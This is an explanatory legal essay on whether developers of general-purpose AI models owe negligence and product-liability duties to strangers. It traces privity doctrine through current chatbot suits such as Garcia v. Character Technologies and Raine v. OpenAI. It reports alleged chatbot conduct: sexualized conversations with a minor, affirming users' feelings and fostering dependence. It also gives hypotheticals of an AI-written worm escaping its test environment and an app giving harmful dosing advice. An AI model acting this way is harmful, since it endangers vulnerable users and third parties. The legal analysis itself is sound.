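# Can an AI developer owe a duty of care to someone it has no relationship with?

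## What is a duty of care, and when does the law require a relationship for one?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given person. It is part of negligence law, the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that lets people sue for compensation when someone else's carelessness hurts them. The careless person is liable only if they owed a duty of care to the person who was hurt.

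A doctor clearly owes a duty of care to a patient. The law is less clear for developers, the companies that make general-purpose AI models. These models, also called foundation models, learn from broad data, can do many tasks and can be built into many products. A developer may have no dealings with the people its model affects. Some of them use the developer's own chatbot, some use a product that a different company, the deployer, has built on the model, and others are third parties who never use it. American courts have begun to hear suits over such models. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to their developers under existing law. Many injured people therefore have a claim only if developers owe a duty to strangers.

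### The four elements

In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court listed four things a plaintiff must prove in a negligence case: a duty to meet some standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages. Jurors normally decide breach. Steenson (2023) notes that they do so when reasonable people could differ over whether the defendant was careful enough.

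A judge decides whether a duty exists, often before anyone has heard evidence. On a motion to dismiss, the judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and considers whether they would amount to a legal claim. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, calls a no-duty ruling a blanket judgment about a whole category of claims. A jury that clears a developer finds only that the company took enough care on that occasion, whereas a no-duty ruling protects every company in the same position from such claims, however careless it was. Choi adds that defendants rarely contest duty, because modern courts define it so broadly, and the disputes that do arise concern borderline cases.

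### How the need for a contract fell away

In the early nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made or badly kept thing could generally win damages from whoever was responsible for it only if the two had a contract, a link lawyers call privity. The classic case is *Winterbottom v. Wright*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in 1842. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it safe. Other contractors, who supplied the horses and coachmen, hired Winterbottom to drive it. In August 1840 the coach broke down because of hidden defects, threw him from his seat and lamed him for life. He sued Wright, with whom he had no contract, and lost.

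The judges worried that such suits would have no limit. If the driver could sue, Lord Abinger reasoned, then so could every passenger, "or even any person passing along the road". Wright's barrister had given the example of a recent railway accident at Versailles, after which every victim might have sued the maker of the defective axle. Baron Rolfe gave a narrower reason, that the only duty Winterbottom had alleged was one Wright took on by contract, and Wright owed that duty to the Postmaster-General. On this reading, the case leaves room for a duty that doesn't come from a contract.

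American courts recognized a duty of care to people outside the contract in cases about dangerous goods. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a seller mislabeled a poison and sold it to a druggist, who sold it on. The customer won damages from the original seller. New York's judges later extended the principle to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals considered a car that Buick had sold to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. One wheel was made of defective wood. Its spokes crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and had not inspected it.

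Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that a maker owes a duty of care to users other than the buyer, "irrespective of contract", if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made and the maker knows that those users will use it without new tests. Buick argued that it had to protect only the dealer, but Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car.

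He also limited the ruling. The danger had to be probable, since almost anything can be dangerous if defective. He left open whether makers of component parts owe the duty too, because the manufacturer of the finished product ought to inspect the parts, and its failure to do so may be an intervening cause of the injury. A general-purpose model inside another company's app is in much the same position as the wheel in the Buick.

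Britain followed with the House of Lords' *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), decided by three votes to two. Mrs Donoghue alleged that a friend bought her a ginger beer at a café in Paisley, and that she had drunk some of it before a decomposed snail floated out of the dark opaque bottle. Because her friend had bought the drink, she had no contract with the café or the manufacturer. Taking her allegations as true, the majority held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the final consumer when it sends out a product in a form that leaves no reasonable possibility of inspection on the way.

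Lord Atkin based the ruling on the broader principle that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours. He defined neighbours as "persons who are so closely and directly affected by my act" that one ought to have them in mind. He called this closeness proximity and said it covers more than physical nearness. English law thus no longer required a contract, but it still required some connection between the parties. Most American courts have gone further for one type of harm.

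### The American rule for physical harm

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements. They are not binding until a court adopts them, but courts often do. Under section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm (bodily injury or property damage) ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care. The rule does not depend on who the victim is or whether the parties have met. A court may make an exception for a class of cases, but only for a reason of principle or policy.

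Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, apply this to AI companies. They write that a company owes the general duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that this duty does not come from contract. In one of their examples, researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines have no relationship with the company, but Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the company is liable to them under existing law if its precautions were inadequate.

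That is the usual American position, though each state has its own tort law. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the Third Restatement's approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) and told the state's courts to stop weighing foreseeability when they decide duty, as Sloven (2015) recounts in *Who Could Have Seen This Coming?*. Judges in other states still weigh it at that stage, and some states have rejected the Restatement's approach outright, according to Steenson. Arizona is one of these. In *Quiroz*, a man died of a cancer that his family traced to asbestos dust his father had carried home from work on his clothes. The injury was physical and the employer's operations had produced the dust, but the court held that the employer owed the son no duty because it found neither a special relationship between them nor a public policy that would create one. In a state like that, a stranger injured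 by an AI system cannot establish a duty just by pointing to the risk.

Stapleton (2009) observes that the Restatement presumes a duty under section 7 if the defendant's conduct "creates a risk" and presumes none under section 37 if it does not, but never defines the phrase. A developer can argue that the deployer created the risk by putting the model to a dangerous use, or that the user did. Choi expects a further dispute over distant victims of freely available AI services, whom the developer could not have foreseen at release. Some courts might find no duty to them, while others might accept the duty but treat the injury as too remote from the carelessness, a causation issue that often goes to the jury.

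### Where American courts still look for a relationship

**Pure economic loss** is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own person or property. Wages lost because of an injury in a car crash are not pure economic loss, and the victim can recover them. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock negligently damaged the propeller of a steamboat that the plaintiffs had hired. They lost money while the boat was out of use, but the US Supreme Court denied them recovery because their only connection to the accident was their contract with the boat's owner.

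Choi gives the usual reasons for limiting liability for financial losses. Such losses spread widely and are hard to measure, so liability for them might have no limit, and businesses can allocate the risks among themselves by contract. Exceptions include professional malpractice and some data-breach cases. A person who invites another to rely on a statement may also owe a duty. Cardozo kept this route to liability narrow in *Ultramares* (1931), and the House of Lords opened it in *Hedley Byrne* (1963).

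To illustrate the rule, Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts making intelligent-sounding remarks about the markets. Someone buys shares because of these remarks and loses money. The trader owes that person nothing, even if the loss was entirely foreseeable. Ramakrishnan argues that under orthodox doctrine, a developer whose carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer is in the same position as the trader.

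When someone suffers emotional harm without physical injury, American courts allow negligence claims only in limited situations. A plaintiff may recover if the defendant's carelessness put her in immediate physical danger (the "zone of danger"). Under *Dillon v. Legg* (California, 1968), some people who witness the killing of a close relative can also recover. A few relationships, such as the one between a mortician and the family of the dead, carry their own duty to avoid causing distress.

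Selling someone a product has rarely been enough to create such a duty. In 2011 a New Jersey appeals court held that a restaurant did not owe one to vegetarians it had served meat. Ramakrishnan concludes that a child who suffers severe distress after a model engages her in sexualized conversation would have no negligence claim under settled doctrine, however careless the developer was.

He regards gaps like these as defects and calls them remedial black holes. But he rejects fixing them with a general duty not to cause distress or financial loss, partly because it could make developers liable for retiring a model that users had grown attached to. He wants courts to recognize a narrower duty to take care not to release AI agents whose behavior would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did the same. No established rule currently imposes a duty that broad.

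*There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) begins with a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid the collision, but a bystander on the corner who sees the danger has no duty to act. Tort lawyers explain the difference by distinguishing misfeasance, which is creating or worsening a risk, from nonfeasance, which is failing to protect someone from a risk one did not create.

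Misfeasance can include a failure to act, although its contrast with nonfeasance suggests otherwise. A driver who fails to brake is liable because her driving is the source of the danger. For the same reason, a manufacturer that fails to inspect a wheel commits misfeasance once it has put the car on the road.

In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court preferred to distinguish between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit. Police had attended an accident on black ice and left, and a fatal accident later happened on the same patch. The claimant argued that the police had made matters worse because their arrival led a man who had been trying to warn other drivers to stop. The court held that the police owed no duty to the person killed in the second accident (Deka Chambers, 2024).

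A relationship can give a person a duty to act that a bystander would not have. The duty can come from a special relationship, such as the one between doctor and patient, or from an undertaking, in which a person voluntarily takes on a protective task. *Tarasoff*, the California case about a psychotherapist whose patient threatened to kill someone, is the best-known decision of this type.

### Proximity in England and Canada

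In a new kind of case, courts in England and Canada look for both foreseeable harm and proximity, the closeness between the parties that Lord Atkin described. They do not start from a general duty owed by whoever creates a risk.

English judges spent decades searching for a single test of when a duty of care exists. In the late 1970s the House of Lords moved towards presuming a duty wherever harm was foreseeable, unless there were policy reasons against it. After claims for economic loss multiplied, the courts retreated from that approach. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), a case about company auditors, Lord Bridge said that a duty requires foreseeable damage, a relationship of proximity, and a situation in which it is fair, just and reasonable to impose one. Lawyers then treated these requirements as a test for every case, although Lord Bridge had said that proximity and fairness were little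 more than labels.

The UK Supreme Court corrected this in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Two officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a busy shopping street, and in the struggle the men fell on a frail 76-year-old woman who was walking past. The court held that the police owed her a duty on ordinary principles because their own act had created a foreseeable danger to pedestrians. The suspect's decision to resist did not break the chain of causation, because his resistance was what the officers should have guarded against.

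In *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*, Lord Reed explained that judges should follow precedent where it settles whether a duty exists, as it does for the duties motorists owe other road users and manufacturers owe consumers. Judges should reason by analogy from existing categories, and ask what would be fair, just and reasonable, only in a novel type of case. Goudkamp and Nolan (2023) read the decision as a striking rejection of the search for a general test.

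Proximity has a more formal role in Canadian law. In *Cooper v Hobart* (2001), an investor who had lost money through a mortgage broker sued the official who regulated brokers. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the loss was foreseeable but found no duty, because the regulator had no close and direct relationship with individual investors. The Supreme Court of Canada (2020) later called proximity "the controlling concept" in a suit against a meat processor by sandwich-shop franchisees who had lost business because of its product recall. The franchisees had no contract with the processor, and they lost by five votes to four.

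"Relationship" therefore has a looser meaning in these countries than in the American exceptions. The woman in *Robinson* had never met the officers, but she was near enough to be hurt, and that was sufficient. For physical injury, the English and American approaches will often lead to the same result through different reasoning. But an English court would probably treat a claim against the developer of a general-purpose model as novel, so the claimant would have to persuade the court that the developer resembles a manufacturer. An American plaintiff in a section 7 state could skip that step.

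### One wrong dose, four claimants

Suppose a clinic contracts with an AI developer to use its general-purpose model, and builds an app on it for patients. A patient asks the app how much of a sedating painkiller to take, and it gives a dose several times too high. She takes it and suffers lasting injury. While still drowsy, she drives and hits another car, injuring its driver. The patient's brother hears the news by telephone and develops severe anxiety. The clinic has to shut the app down and loses business. Assume the developer was careless, for example because it never tested the model on medical questions.

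The patient has a contract with the clinic but not with the developer. Under the usual American rule she does not need one, because her harm is bodily and the developer helped create the risk by releasing the model. She can also claim lost wages because they result from the injury. The developer's best arguments are that the clinic created the risk or should have caught the error. *MacPherson* and *Donoghue* both concerned goods that reached the user without further inspection, whereas a clinic that builds a medical app can test it.

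The other driver never used the app and may never have heard of it. He is Lord Abinger's "person passing along the road", the claimant the judges of 1842 most feared. Today the lack of any relationship does not by itself defeat his claim. It is still weaker than the patient's, because a court may think a road accident too remote from a chatbot's answer, or may regard the patient's decision to drive as an intervening cause.

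The brother's claim almost certainly fails. He suffered no physical injury, was never in danger, did not see the crash, and has no other connection to the developer. If he had been in the passenger seat, he would have been in the zone of danger and could have argued for a duty.

The clinic's loss is purely economic, so it too needs a relationship with the developer. Their contract creates one, and its terms will largely decide what the clinic can recover. A clinic that had bought the finished app from a software firm would have no contract with the developer and would be in much the same position as the Canadian franchisees.

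Suppose instead that the model gives no dose. A pharmacist has misprinted the dose on the label, and the patient mentions it while asking the app about something else. The app answers her question without pointing out the error. The pharmacist created the danger, so the developer looks more like the bystander on the corner. Even though her injury is physical, the patient would probably have no claim against the developer unless the app had undertaken to check her medication or a court saw a special relationship between her and the developer.

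| Kind of harm | Claimant in the example | Relationship with the developer usually required in American law |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury or property damage from a risk the developer created | Patient; other driver | None, though some states also require foreseeability or a recognized relationship |
| Emotional harm alone | Brother | A special relationship, unless the claimant was in the zone of danger or witnessed a close relative's injury |
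| Pure economic loss | Clinic | A contract, invited reliance or another special relationship |
| Injury from a danger the developer did not create | Patient with the misprinted label | A special relationship or an undertaking |

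## Does the maker of a chatbot owe its users the duty a manufacturer owes?

The patient who took the wrong dose was using something a company had put on the market. American law covers that situation with product liability rules, which grew out of cases like *MacPherson*. Under these rules, selling a product creates the duty. If a chatbot counts as a product, its developer owes a duty to every user, and the lack of a relationship is no defense.

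### What a manufacturer owes

Most states follow section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* or a similar rule of strict liability. A business that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product must pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the business took every possible care. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court extended this protection to foreseeable bystanders.

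The plaintiff still has to prove a defect. A defect can be a production flaw in a single item, such as a cracked bottle, but the suits over chatbots mostly concern design defects and failures to warn, which affect every copy.

Courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. This test works well for simple failures, such as a parked car catching fire, because ordinary consumers know that should not happen. Under the risk-utility test, jurors compare the design with a safer one. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, a California Supreme Court decision, Justice Groban (2026) describes jurors weighing how grave and how likely the danger is against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of the alternative. States differ over which test they use, and California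 accepts both.

The choice of test could matter a lot for a chatbot. Nobody quite knows what an ordinary consumer expects of one, and a developer could argue that people know chatbots make mistakes. The risk-utility test gives jurors a firmer standard, but the trade-offs can be hard. A filter that ended every conversation about suicide might protect some users and cut off others who had nobody else to talk to.

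A product with an acceptable design can still be defective if it lacks a warning. Groban explains that in California, the plaintiff must show that the maker knew or had reason to know of the danger, had no reason to think users would recognize it, and did not take reasonable care to warn them.

That last requirement is ordinary negligence, and the two bodies of law also overlap in design cases. A plaintiff can claim that the maker designed the product carelessly, which means proving both a defect and the carelessness behind it. This is harder than proving strict liability, but plaintiffs do it partly in case the judge decides that the thing is not a product. That ruling would defeat the strict-liability claim, but the negligence claim might survive.

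### Product or service?

People who provide services, such as surgeons and plumbers, are generally liable only for carelessness. Strict liability applies to products, which the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines as tangible personal property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, also count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way.

A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category. It has no physical form, its developer can change it overnight, and it answers each person individually, as an adviser would. But one company designs it and supplies it to millions of people who cannot inspect how it works. Much the same situation led judges to impose strict liability on manufacturers.

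Chatbots also produce words, and courts generally refuse to treat words or ideas as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited decisions that rejected strict liability for *Dungeons & Dragons* literature and for video games that plaintiffs blamed for violence. A federal appeals court also rejected strict liability for a mushroom guide in *Winter v. Putnam* (1991). Judges distinguish ideas from the object that carries them, so a publisher could be strictly liable for a book printed with poisonous ink but not for one that gives bad advice.

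Conway found that courts disagree about whether online platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial court thought Facebook was more like a service, although it did not consider whether the recommendation algorithms might be products. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product. The plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, blamed the app for distracting the driver, so the claim was about how the app worked and not about any idea in it. Few appellate courts have addressed the question, and it remains open in most states. A European Union directive counts software as a product.

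### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies makes Character A.I., an app for chatting with bots that play fictional characters, celebrities and other roles. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He mostly talked to bots based on *Game of Thrones* characters, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and thought social media was the cause. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the bots.

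Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before and after running the company. The defendants moved to dismiss, so Conway had to take Garcia's account as true.

Against the negligence claim, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Under Florida law, a person ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide, but can take one on by assuming custody and control, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son but argued that its control over the app was enough. Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this. The claim would probably have failed if it had depended on a special relationship.

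Conway still found a duty, relying on *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, citing, for example, Google employees' worry that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Conway concluded that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and could control that risk, so they had to reduce it or make sure that others took sufficient precautions.

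This is Florida's version of the reasoning in section 7 of the Third Restatement. Sewell had a connection with the company, since he paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, but Conway did not rely on it. The same reasoning would cover a user who had never paid, and perhaps someone who had never opened the app. It would not work in a state like Arizona, where foreseeable risk does not create a duty. Even in Florida, a higher court might question it, because Conway applied the *McCain* rule in a few sentences and did not explain why it should prevail over the narrower rule about suicide.

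On strict liability, the defendants argued that Character A.I. was a service rather than a product. Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions. She reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Sewell, the alleged design defects had made them possible.

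The distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to a missing age check. It is much harder to apply to a character that stutters and says "Uhm" to seem nervous, because that is a design choice that users encounter only as words. The same is true of a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, which is central to the later suits against OpenAI. If a court treated every feature of a model's conversation as design, the rule that ideas are not products would have little effect, but treating them all as expression would put the most serious complaints about chatbots outside strict liability.

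Conway also let the failure-to-warn claim continue. The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged a history of monitoring her son's technology or reading warnings, but Conway knew of no authority that required this. She found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. Conway rejected only one claim on its merits, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact and the conduct was directed at Sewell while his mother was absent. She allowed the claims against Google to proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the bots' output was protected speech.

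The ruling establishes less than its wording may suggest. Conway did not find that the app was defective, that the company was careless or that the app caused Sewell's death. Other judges, including Florida state judges, may find her reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on duty.

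### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the California suits

Unlike Character A.I., which sells companionship, ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California student who died by suicide in 2025, brought the first prominent death case against its developer, OpenAI. They sued in San Francisco that August, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation is useful under the risk-utility test because it is hard to call a safeguard infeasible when the company already uses it elsewhere.

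In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The company argued that a full reading of his chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed misuse, pointing to terms that forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm.

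Either defense could succeed even if OpenAI owed Raine a duty, but the same evidence supports one and somewhat weakens the other. Makers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a developer whose chatbot recommends help more than 100 times foresaw such conversations. However, a jury might regard those recommendations as reasonable care.

No jury will consider this question soon. On February 3, 2026, in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father opposed including his case. Murphy stayed all twelve suits and barred further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over. This delayed when a California judge could rule on whether the alleged facts give rise to a duty.

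The lawyers who asked for coordination consistently allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn of its risks, and that its design made users psychologically dependent. They point to its memory of intimate details, its imitation of empathy, its tendency to affirm whatever users feel and its round-the-clock availability. Of the eight suits they described, five concerned deaths and two concerned minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four included negligence per se, a claim that the defendant was negligent simply because it broke a safety statute. The lawyers acknowledge "a paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots.

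By July 2026 there were about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the families, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. On December 1 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, 2026, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). It seems that no judge in the coordinated proceeding has yet ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI owed its users a duty.

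The Daily Journal reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a separate federal suit in favor of the state proceeding, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about. A company might know that its chatbot could encourage users to harm themselves without knowing that it could encourage them to harm others. Plaintiffs may therefore have to prove the developer's knowledge separately for each kind of harm.

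### What happened when a jury heard a similar case

The litigation over social media addiction is probably the closest comparison to have gone through a full trial. It involves many of the same legal theories as the chatbot cases and some of the same lawyers.

Two judges ruled on these claims in late 2023, and both found a duty, but for different reasons. In federal court in northern California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers compared each alleged defect with features of physical goods, without deciding whether a whole platform is a product. She likened parental controls, for instance, to the locks on medicine bottles. On this basis she let plaintiffs pursue claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks, obstacles to deleting an account and filters that alter a person's appearance. She held that the companies, as makers of products, had to design them reasonably safely and warn users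 of defects. Section 230 blocked other claims, including those about endless feeds.

In the California state courts, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the strict product-liability claims but allowed negligence claims to continue, so plaintiffs who could not show that Instagram was a product could still argue that Meta had designed it carelessly.

Kuhl presided over the first of these cases to reach a jury, in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, K.G.M., said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age because of their design. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube shows that jurors found it negligent in "the design or operation" of its platform and found that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that YouTube knew or should have known of the danger to minors, that users would not realize it, and that a reasonable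 platform designer or operator would have warned them. These findings closely follow the ordinary test for failure to warn, but the form does not contain the words "product" or "defect".

The jury reached similar conclusions about Meta. It awarded $3 million in compensation and, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was to pay 70% of each sum and Google, YouTube's owner, 30%. The vote on negligence was ten to two after a trial of almost eight weeks, the Daily Journal reported.

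Both companies asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on June 9, 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", and noted that jurors were repeatedly instructed not to consider content. The companies appealed in July, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

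The verdict shows that a jury can decide a negligent-design claim against a software company without much difficulty over whether software is a product. It isn't a precedent, and an appeals court may reverse it. A chatbot trial would also run differently. Other people create most of what appears on Instagram, so a judge can tell jurors to ignore the posts and consider the feed. But OpenAI's own model writes every reply its chatbot gives, and it is difficult to see what a jury would have left to consider if it had to ignore the replies.

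### If the product is not defective

Two months after Kuhl's ruling, the California Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer can owe a duty of care over a product that has no defect. Patients who took TDF, an HIV drug made by Gilead, said it had injured their kidneys, bones or teeth. They accepted that TDF was not defective, but alleged that Gilead had already invented a newer, safer HIV drug, TAF, and had shelved it in 2004 to protect TDF's sales. Gilead denied this and said it had not known that TAF was safer. It resumed work on TAF in 2010 and won approval for it in 2015.

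The patients relied on section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A lower appeals court accepted their argument in 2024, but the Supreme Court did not. Groban, writing for the majority, expressed "substantial doubt" that drug makers owe any general duty in their development decisions beyond the duty to make and sell products free from defects. If they did, he reasoned, plaintiffs could avoid the established tests for a defect just by calling the company unreasonable, and juries would second-guess research priorities.

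The court did not finally decide that point. It held that even if a broader duty exists, California's usual policy factors call for an exception in this situation. TAF had not gone through large-scale trials. The only human study had lasted two weeks and involved 30 people, 20 of whom took TAF. Whether the delay injured anyone depended on later trials and on decisions by regulators that Gilead did not control. The majority also feared that a duty would burden drug makers and discourage research. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that the jury should decide what Gilead knew.

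The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT suits are in a different position because they allege that the chatbot is defective. *Gilead* would matter more to someone who could not prove a defect and argued instead that a developer had been too slow to release a safer model. Some of the court's reasons would still apply, above all its reluctance to let juries judge research decisions in hindsight. Others would not, because a developer does not usually need a regulator's approval to add a safeguard and can often test one on live users within days. If it has already built the safeguard and left it switched off, there is no long chain of uncertain events like the one that troubled the court.

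Plaintiffs call ChatGPT a product to obtain strict liability, but *Gilead* suggests that OpenAI's duty as the maker of a product may extend only to defects. If ChatGPT is a service, plaintiffs lose strict liability but keep the general duty under section 1714, and they don't have to prove a defect. K.G.M. won on roughly that basis.

In most design cases the two approaches will probably lead to the same result, since jurors who think a company was careless to omit a cheap safeguard will usually also think the design defective. The results could differ when a claim concerns how a company runs its chatbot from day to day. Suppose ChatGPT's software correctly flags a user in crisis, but the staff who should review the alert ignore it for a week. The design worked, so a defect claim looks weak. A claim that OpenAI ran its service carelessly looks stronger, although OpenAI could reply that it did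 not create the crisis and had no duty to step in.

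## Does the duty reach people harmed through another company's product?

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine each used an app made by the company their parents sued. But many people use a general-purpose model only through another company's product. Suppose a software firm builds a house-cleaning app on a developer's model. A tenant asks the app how to clear a smelly drain, and it tells him to pour in bleach and then an acidic descaler. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which seeps into the next apartment and scars the lungs of a neighbor who has never used the app or heard of the developer.

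In a state that follows section 7 of the Third Restatement, a person physically injured through another company's app doesn't need a relationship with the AI developer for the developer to owe her a duty of care. But the developer will argue that the other company alone should pay, because it chose the use, wrote the app's instructions and put it on the market. In *MacPherson*, Cardozo left open whether the maker of a component can be liable to people injured by the finished product.

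### The model as a component

Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a component supplier is liable if its part is defective and the defect causes the harm, even if the supplier had no role in the finished product. A supplier of a sound part is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The drafters added that a raw material such as sand or kerosene cannot have a defective design. They also thought that a supplier need not warn a sophisticated buyer that a part is unsuitable for the buyer's own special purpose.

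The litigation over Teflon jaw implants shows how well this rule can protect a general-purpose supplier. Vitek, a Texas company, made the implants with DuPont's Teflon, and the implants broke down in patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996, because Teflon had many safe uses and Vitek had designed the implant.

A developer would like courts to treat its model like Teflon. The comparison fits a model that behaves well until a customer puts it to a strange use, but it fits the cleaning app less well. The firm may have written only a short instruction to be helpful about housework, and the model produced the dangerous answer. If the model gives the same answer to anyone who asks, the neighbor can argue that the component was defective before the firm used it. If the answer appeared only after the firm retrained the model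 on its own material, the developer has a much better defense.

In *Garcia*, Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character A.I., so Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied section 5 to an AI model. Character A.I.'s founders had worked on an earlier language model called LaMDA while at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google had "invented and initially built" the model behind the app. Conway held that if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and Conway thought that allegation was enough.

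Conway also found that the complaint suggested Google had substantially participated in integrating the model into the app. Google had provided the cloud computing and specialized chips that ran the model, and Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without them. Conway contrasted this with a case about car seats, in which the seat maker had not participated enough even though it had designed the seats with the carmaker. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which Garcia blamed for her son's death.

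The part about cloud computing is the least convincing. Renting out computing power is not obviously the same as helping to design a product, and if it were, every large cloud company would risk liability for its customers' AI systems. The distinction between publishing a technology and supplying it seems sounder. A developer supplies a component when it sells access to its model, but not when it publishes a research paper. An open-weight release falls somewhere in between. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so the technology is public, but the public also gets a working component that anyone can download, alter and run.

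Conway also let a claim against Google for aiding and abetting continue. That claim does not depend on a duty of care to the victim, but it requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. A developer that was merely careless about a customer's product would not be liable under it.

### Leaving the warning to the firm in the middle

The developer can't warn the neighbor because it doesn't know who she is. Tort law has long allowed some suppliers to rely on their customers to warn users. For example, a chemical company that fills a factory's storage tank can't label every bottle the factory later sells. This is the bulk-supplier doctrine, and a related doctrine covers sales to sophisticated purchasers, who already know the danger. Under section 388 of the Second Restatement, the supplier's reliance must be reasonable, given how dangerous the product is, how reliable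 the customer is and how hard it would be to warn users directly.

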